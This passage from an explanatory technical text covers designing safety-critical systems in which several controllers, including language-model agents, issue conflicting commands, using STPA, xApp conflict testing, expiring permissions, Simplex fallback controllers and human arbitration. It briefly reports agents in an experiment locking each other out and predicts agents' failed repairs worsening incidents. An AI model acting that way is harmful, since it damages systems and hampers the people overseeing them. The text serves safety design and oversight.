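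Using several agents helps more with searching than with deciding. Anthropic had 45 agents running Mythos Preview, which could coordinate through a forum, look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Agents that worked independently in assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's findings were outside those parts, and within them the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so each found many that the other missed.

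Even there, a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each reported flaw was new and real. A shared system could likewise have several agents propose commands and one issue them. The issuing agent would need a backup, and its mistakes would affect the whole system. It would also need a rule for whose instructions take priority. If the system's three users still wanted different languages (Rust, Go and TypeScript), one of them or someone with authority over them would have to choose.

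## Designing safety-critical systems for disagreement

Designers can find many conflicts before a system goes into service and decide in advance how it will handle those they miss. This preparation matters most where a wrong command can injure someone or destroy equipment.

### A hazard analysis for several controllers

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous commands while a system is still being designed. Older methods mostly look for parts that could fail, but Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also happen when no part has failed. In one of their examples, rental cars had an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The motion of car ferries in Washington State triggered the device, so the cars could not drive off and the ferry service stopped.

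For the shared battery, the analysis might go like this:

1. The designer lists the losses to prevent, such as a building without power during an outage, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a reserve below 200 kWh.
2. The designer draws all the controllers, with an arrow for each command and each measurement, and checks their responsibilities for conflicts and gaps.
3. For each command, the designer works out when it would be unsafe.
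4. The designer looks for the causes of each unsafe command, and for reasons why the battery might not carry out a safe one.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI systems, explains that inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. Here the constraint is that the battery must hold at least 200 kWh.

In the drawing, both controllers set the battery's power and neither can command the other, so their control overlaps. Leveson and Thomas note that parallel controllers are useful in emergencies because any of them can stop a dangerous operation without asking permission. However, each may assume another will act. A chain of command makes responsibilities clearer but reacts more slowly.

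The drawing also shows that no controller has the job of supplying the building when an outage begins. The cost controller discharges the battery when electricity is expensive, and the reserve controller keeps it charged, so a full battery could go unused during an outage.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Problem | Example with the battery |
|---|---|
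| The command is missing | Nobody commands a discharge when an outage begins |
| The command itself is unsafe | The cost controller commands a discharge when the battery holds 150 kWh |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The reserve controller starts charging only after a storm has cut the supply |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The cost controller starts a discharge at 250 kWh and continues below 200 kWh |

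Each entry has to describe the real state of the system, not a controller's estimate of it. If a stuck gauge leads the cost controller to discharge a nearly empty battery, the stuck gauge belongs in step 4 as a cause. Other possible causes in that step are a conflicting command from another controller and a wrong priority order in the device.

The designer also lists an unsafe command when a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may not work.

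According to the handbook, comparative studies showed that STPA found every accident scenario that older methods did, and many more. Leveson helped develop the method, and a longer list of scenarios does not by itself prove that a system will have fewer accidents. But the analysis is worthwhile because it can reveal problems like the gap in the battery's design, which no test of either controller alone would have found.

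### Commands that are unsafe in combination

Some commands are unsafe only in combination, like those of the two car chargers that together overload a transformer. A designer can record this in the table by adding the condition "while the other charger is running", but only if they anticipate the combination.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to search for such combinations systematically. Its method, STPA-Teaming, covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In the battery example, each controller can charge, discharge or do nothing, which makes nine combinations. If both do nothing in an outage, the building has no power. A transfer can go wrong if the cost controller hands over control at eight o'clock but leaves its discharge command in force.

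Ten controllers with three possible commands each can produce 59,049 combinations, too many to review one by one. Kopeikin uses abstraction to keep the number manageable and automates part of the search. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, his method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Part of the gain may come simply from analysing the system a second time.

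Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues have already applied a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to drones at Norway's defence research institute (*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, 2026).

Unlike the test for nonconflicting supervisors, these methods do not require a mathematical model of the controllers, so they also work for people and language-model agents. However, the results depend on the analyst's judgement.

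### Testing xApps before deployment

Designers can also look for conflicts by running the controllers in a sandbox, a test environment where they can do no harm. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for xApps. The system records how each xApp behaves alone under various conditions, then compares the records of any two that an operator wants to install together. With 20 xApps, this takes 20 sets of tests, whereas testing every pair would take 190.

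PACIFISTA compares the values that each xApp sets. For any value x, it calculates the share of the time each xApp set x or less. One measure of conflict is the largest difference between these shares, and another is the average difference over the whole scale. Suppose one controller always requests 50 kW and another always requests 51 kW, on a scale from 0 to 100 kW. The largest difference is 1, the maximum, although the requests are almost the same. The average difference is only 0.01, so it better reflects how serious a conflict is.

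In one test, an xApp that maximises throughput achieved a median download speed of about 4 Mbps when running alone. An energy-saving xApp running alone used about 5 of the 50 available radio blocks. When both ran together, the allocation oscillated. The median speed was about half what the throughput xApp achieved alone, and the network used more blocks than with only the energy-saving xApp.

Brach del Prever and colleagues also report that users lost 16% of their throughput in a case where the xApps had similar goals, and that performance fell by up to 30% when the xApps had conflicting goals. The drop by half in their own example is larger than 30%, so the two figures probably come from different measures or conditions.

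An operator can prohibit combinations of xApps whose scores exceed a chosen limit, but some of these xApps could coexist much of the time. When few people are using the network, for example, the throughput xApp also needs few blocks.

The scores measure how much the xApps disagree, not how much the network suffers. In a follow-up, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, estimate the effect on performance by weighting each xApp's record by how often it sends commands. If xApp i sends a command every τᵢ seconds, its weight is

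wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/τⱼ).

Two xApps that each send a command every second have equal weights, and the network tends to oscillate. If one sends a command every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the faster one has a weight of 98% and its commands mostly prevail.

The formula doesn't account for cases where two xApps send commands equally often but one sends shortly after the other. The researchers suggest replacing τ with the time each command stays in force, such as 0.8 and 0.2 seconds. But their formula would then give a weight of only 20% to the xApp whose commands are in force 80% of the time. The weights should instead be the shares of time, here 80% and 20%.

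The researchers report accurate predictions in a test with two xApps. Their method assumes that neither xApp behaves very differently when the other is present. This assumption is doubtful even in their own test, because both xApps changed the current allocation in steps of three blocks, so each xApp's next command started from the value the other had left.

The assumption is even less plausible for language-model agents. An agent from Anthropic's migration experiment would probably just have migrated the backend if tested alone. The lockouts began only when agents encountered each other. Designers have to test such agents together because separate records are not enough.

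### One owner per actuator

The simplest safeguard against alternating commands is to let only one controller command each actuator. The other controllers send their requests to that one. If a neutral program had sole control of the battery, the cost controller and the reserve controller could no longer reverse each other's commands every five seconds.

When one agent is put in charge of a device, the device itself has to reject commands from anyone else. Assigning authority in the prompt may not be enough, since naming one agent chief executive that way made little difference in Anthropic's computer-game experiment.

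An actuator's sole owner still has to choose between conflicting goals, such as selling energy and storing it, but somebody can write a rule for that choice. Separate owners can also work against each other, as when one agent controls a room's heater and another controls its cooler. It's therefore safer to assign an owner to each quantity, such as the room's temperature, and give that owner control of all the actuators that affect it.

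### Permissions that expire and version checks

An owner that crashes while it holds the battery leaves everyone else waiting. To prevent this, designers can give each permission an expiry time, after which another controller can take over. The danger is that the first controller may only have been slow:

1. The cost controller receives permission number 7 for 60 seconds and then freezes.
2. The permission expires, and the reserve controller receives permission number 8.
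3. The cost controller resumes, unaware of the delay, and sends a command to discharge.

A version check solves this. Every command carries the number of its permission, and the battery rejects any command numbered below the newest permission issued. Permission 8 must reach the battery as soon as it reaches the reserve controller. Otherwise, the battery might accept the old command before the reserve controller has sent one of its own.

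The check also has to happen when the command takes effect. At Amazon, the slow program checked its plan only at the start, and the plan was out of date by the time the program applied it.

Commands should expire too. If only the permission expires, the battery may continue to discharge with no controller in charge. If the permission lasts 60 seconds, a crash can leave the battery without a controller for up to a minute, but if it lasts only 10, a language-model agent that takes 30 seconds to reply would lose its permission while still working.

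A decision with a newer number may no longer make sense. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of AI-run telephone and data networks, proposes storing each decision with the assumptions behind it. In the paper's example, a controller decides to switch off a radio carrier (a band of frequencies) because traffic is low. Before this happens, another controller forecasts a rise in traffic. A separate checking layer would notice that the first controller's assumption no longer holds and reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off.

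Such assumptions are hard to extract from a language model, so Belter and Głąbowski suggest recording the state of the network when the decision is made. If nothing else is known, the layer treats the decision as valid only while those conditions last.

### A time limit with a stated default

An arbiter that takes too long can be as harmful as one that decides badly. Belter and Głąbowski give a simple condition for the time available:

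T_decision + T_assurance + T_enforcement ≤ T_control.

T_assurance is the time available to check the decision and resolve any conflict. In a one-second control loop where the controller needs 600 milliseconds to decide and the command takes 250 milliseconds to carry out, T_assurance is 150 milliseconds. That may be enough to compare a few numbers, but not to consult a language model that takes several seconds.

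If a conflict is not resolved in time, the system needs a default chosen in advance. Belter and Głąbowski propose rejecting the lower-priority command and carrying out the other. "Last write wins" is also a default, but often nobody chose it, and it does not favour the safer command.

### A simple controller that can take over

None of these safeguards helps if the controller in charge is simply wrong. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simpler one whose safety engineers have verified. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes its three parts:

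- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. It could be a language-model agent.
- The baseline controller may perform less well, but is verified as safe.
- The decision module checks the advanced controller's commands and switches to the baseline controller when necessary.

The decision module must switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the system out of forbidden states. States from which it can do so are called recoverable. Designers commonly shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that covers the greatest change possible before the next check. The module then switches as soon as the system leaves this smaller set.

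Suppose the battery must never fall below 200 kWh. The baseline controller reduces any discharge evenly to zero over two minutes, then charges the battery at 100 kW. Stopping from full power uses 1.7 kWh, so the battery is recoverable if it holds at least 201.7 kWh. If the decision module checks every five minutes, the battery can lose another 8.3 kWh between checks. So the module has to switch to the baseline controller when it finds less than 210 kWh.

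The system also needs a rule for switching back to the agent. If the agent regained control at 210 kWh, it could resume the discharge and lose control again at the next check. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that such switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. It proposes keeping the baseline controller active for a minimum time, long enough for the system to settle.

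*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) bases the return on the size of the safety margin instead. One part of its condition is

h ≥ m · η · |dh/dt|,

where h is the safety margin, η is the time between checks and m is the number of checks for which the advanced controller should be able to stay in charge. For the battery, h can be the energy above 210 kWh. While the battery charges at 100 kW, h changes by 8.3 kWh per check. If m is 6, the agent regains control at 260 kWh and can then discharge at full power for half an hour.

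This only slows the switching, as a minimum hold time would. If the agent keeps discharging the battery, the charge will still cycle between about 210 and 260 kWh. A designer could therefore lock the agent out after it loses control for the third time in a day, until a person has found the cause.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies a deeper limit on safe switching rules, which is the difficulty of calculating which states are recoverable. If the designer overestimates the set of recoverable states, the baseline controller takes over too late. Underestimating it makes the baseline controller take over when there is no danger, so the system loses much of the benefit of the advanced controller.

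When a system has several advanced controllers, their baseline controllers can also conflict. Suppose two production lines each have a baseline controller that empties the line into the same overflow tank. Either controller can do this safely alone, but the tank cannot hold the contents of both lines. Belter and Głąbowski note that researchers have extended Simplex to groups of agents, but that nobody has a general method for separately developed controllers that work at different speeds and share resources.

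### Safe states

A safe state is a condition the system can be left in without harm while a conflict is unresolved. It must be reachable from any state the system may be in and remain safe for as long as the conflict may last.

| System | Safe state | What it takes to get there | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Stopped with the brakes on | A moment of braking | Usually for hours |
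| Car on a motorway | Stopped off the road | Braking, steering and a free place to stop | Until help arrives, if other traffic keeps clear |
| Aircraft in flight | Parked on the ground | A controlled descent and landing | Indefinitely |

Cutting the power to a warehouse robot's motors is usually enough to make it safe, if the brakes engage without power. Exceptions include a robot that is holding a heavy load in the air or has stopped in front of a fire exit.

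Stopping in its lane is unsafe for a car because other cars may hit it. A car travelling at 108 km/h that slows gently, by 2 metres per second every second, needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. A controller has to steer it throughout, so the designer must choose in advance which one steers during a conflict.

An aircraft has no safe state in the air. Level flight gives the crew time only while the aircraft has fuel and a clear path, so the priority is to keep one working controller in charge until landing, as happened by luck on the AFTI/F-16.

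Shutting a system down can disable the equipment that makes the shutdown safe. Leveson and Thomas describe lithium-ion batteries that malfunctioned on aircraft in 2013. A ventilation system should have removed the smoke by operating valves, but the malfunction shut down the unit that powered it. A designer has to check that brakes, valves and alarms still work after a shutdown.

### How long a person has to decide

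Many designs leave unresolved conflicts to a person, which works only if the person has enough time. The time to spare is

time to harm − detection − the person's reaction − the effect of the command.

The reaction includes noticing the alarm, understanding the conflict and choosing a command. With assumed figures, the calculation might look like this:

| | Shared battery | Filling tank | Car approaching an obstacle |
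|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 30 min | 12 min | 4.0 s |
| Detection | 5 min | 1 min | 0.5 s |
| Person's reaction | 15 min | 5 min | 3.0 s |
| Effect of the command | 0 min | 1 min | 1.9 s |
| Time to spare | 10 min | 5 min | −1.4 s |

The battery holds 250 kWh and is discharging at 100 kW, so it reaches the 200 kWh limit in half an hour. The tank from the earlier example overflows after 12 minutes, and its valve takes a minute to close. The car is travelling at 108 km/h and is 120 metres from the obstacle. It needs 56 metres to stop with hard braking, a distance it covers in 1.9 seconds at its current speed.

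A person can arbitrate in time for the battery and the tank, but not for the car. This also depends on who is available. If the battery's operator is asleep and needs 40 minutes to respond, they will be 15 minutes too late.

A system can gain time by slowing down. After five minutes at 100 kW, the battery has about 41.7 kWh left above the limit. If the system halves the discharge rate as soon as it detects the conflict, that energy lasts another 50 minutes, which leaves the sleeping operator 10 minutes to spare.

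Even when a person has enough time to respond, the system needs a default in case they don't. The tank's inlet must start closing within 11 minutes, so the system could wait 10 minutes for the operator and then close it.

AI agents can lengthen the person's reaction time. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents that respond first to computer system failures to handle many incidents, but he also expects that their failed repairs will one day make a complex problem worse. The people who then step in will have to understand both the original fault and what the agents did, perhaps while the agents keep making changes. This is only a prediction, but it suggests that the person should be able to suspend the agents' permissions before starting to investigate.

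### When the arbiter fails or is wrong

A single arbiter is a single point of failure. If it crashes, the battery may receive no commands. Commands that expire limit the damage, because the battery goes to its safe state when the last one runs out. A backup arbiter can take over, but the first may still be running, so the battery should also check which arbiter has the newer permission.

*AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, guidance from the cloud supplier AWS, recommends an arbiter agent that acts only when another agent asks it to resolve a conflict. The arbiter should follow rules that staff can change without reinstalling it, and hand over to a person when it can't resolve a conflict. AWS gives no measurements, and the steps rely on its own products, so the guidance isn't evidence that the design works.

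An arbiter that waits for requests will miss conflicts that the agents do not detect. The battery's two controllers would never request arbitration if their logs showed only accepted commands. An arbiter that is seldom needed may also be broken for weeks before anyone finds out, so operators should test it regularly with staged conflicts.

A working arbiter can still make the wrong decision if it relies on a wrong measurement. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless sensors showed that the aircraft was on the ground, because reverse thrust is dangerous in flight. After a soft landing in a crosswind, the sensors did not register the touchdown. The pilots expected reverse thrust and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. An arbiter should therefore report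 every refusal immediately, so that the controller it refused doesn't act as if its command had succeeded.

### Conflicts that nobody listed

No analysis can list every conflict, because there are too many combinations of controllers and conditions. The four kinds of unsafe command in STPA help designers search for conflicts, but designers still have to work out the conditions under which a command would be unsafe.

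Designers can set a default response for conflicts that no specific rule covers, such as moving to a safe state and alerting a person. The system still has to detect that something is wrong, for example from commands that keep reversing or a measurement outside its normal range.

Such a default costs money each time it is unnecessary. If the battery earns 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour by selling than by storing, an idle hour costs $10. If an outage with an empty battery would cost $20,000, the default is worthwhile when it prevents that loss in more than one of every 2,000 conflicts. In a factory where an hour's stop costs $10,000, the default would have to prevent a $20,000 loss in at least half of conflicts.

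Belter and Głąbowski propose a cautious rule that treats a decision as valid only while conditions stay the same. This has a similar drawback, because conditions in a busy network change constantly and the rule would reject many good decisions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest relaxing it as evidence accumulates about which changes matter.

### Two equally critical controllers

Belter and Głąbowski propose a checking layer that can accept, modify, delay or reject a command, or reverse it afterwards. The choice depends on the operator's policies, how critical each controller's service is, how urgent each command is, whether it can be reversed, and how much harm the conflict could do. They have not yet tested the design.

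They leave open what to do when both controllers are equally critical, or when the controllers' goals can't be measured on the same scale. Their default is to reject the lower-priority command, which doesn't resolve the conflict if neither command has lower priority.

Suppose the battery can supply 100 kW during an outage, while a hospital's ventilation and its fire pumps each request 60 kW. If either can run safely at 40 kW, the arbiter can reduce its request. If either can wait ten minutes, the arbiter can delay it. If both need full power immediately, a tie-break still produces a decision in time, but one critical service fails either way. The designer has to provide the missing 20 kW beforehand, with a larger battery or a second power source, because no arbitration rule can supply it.
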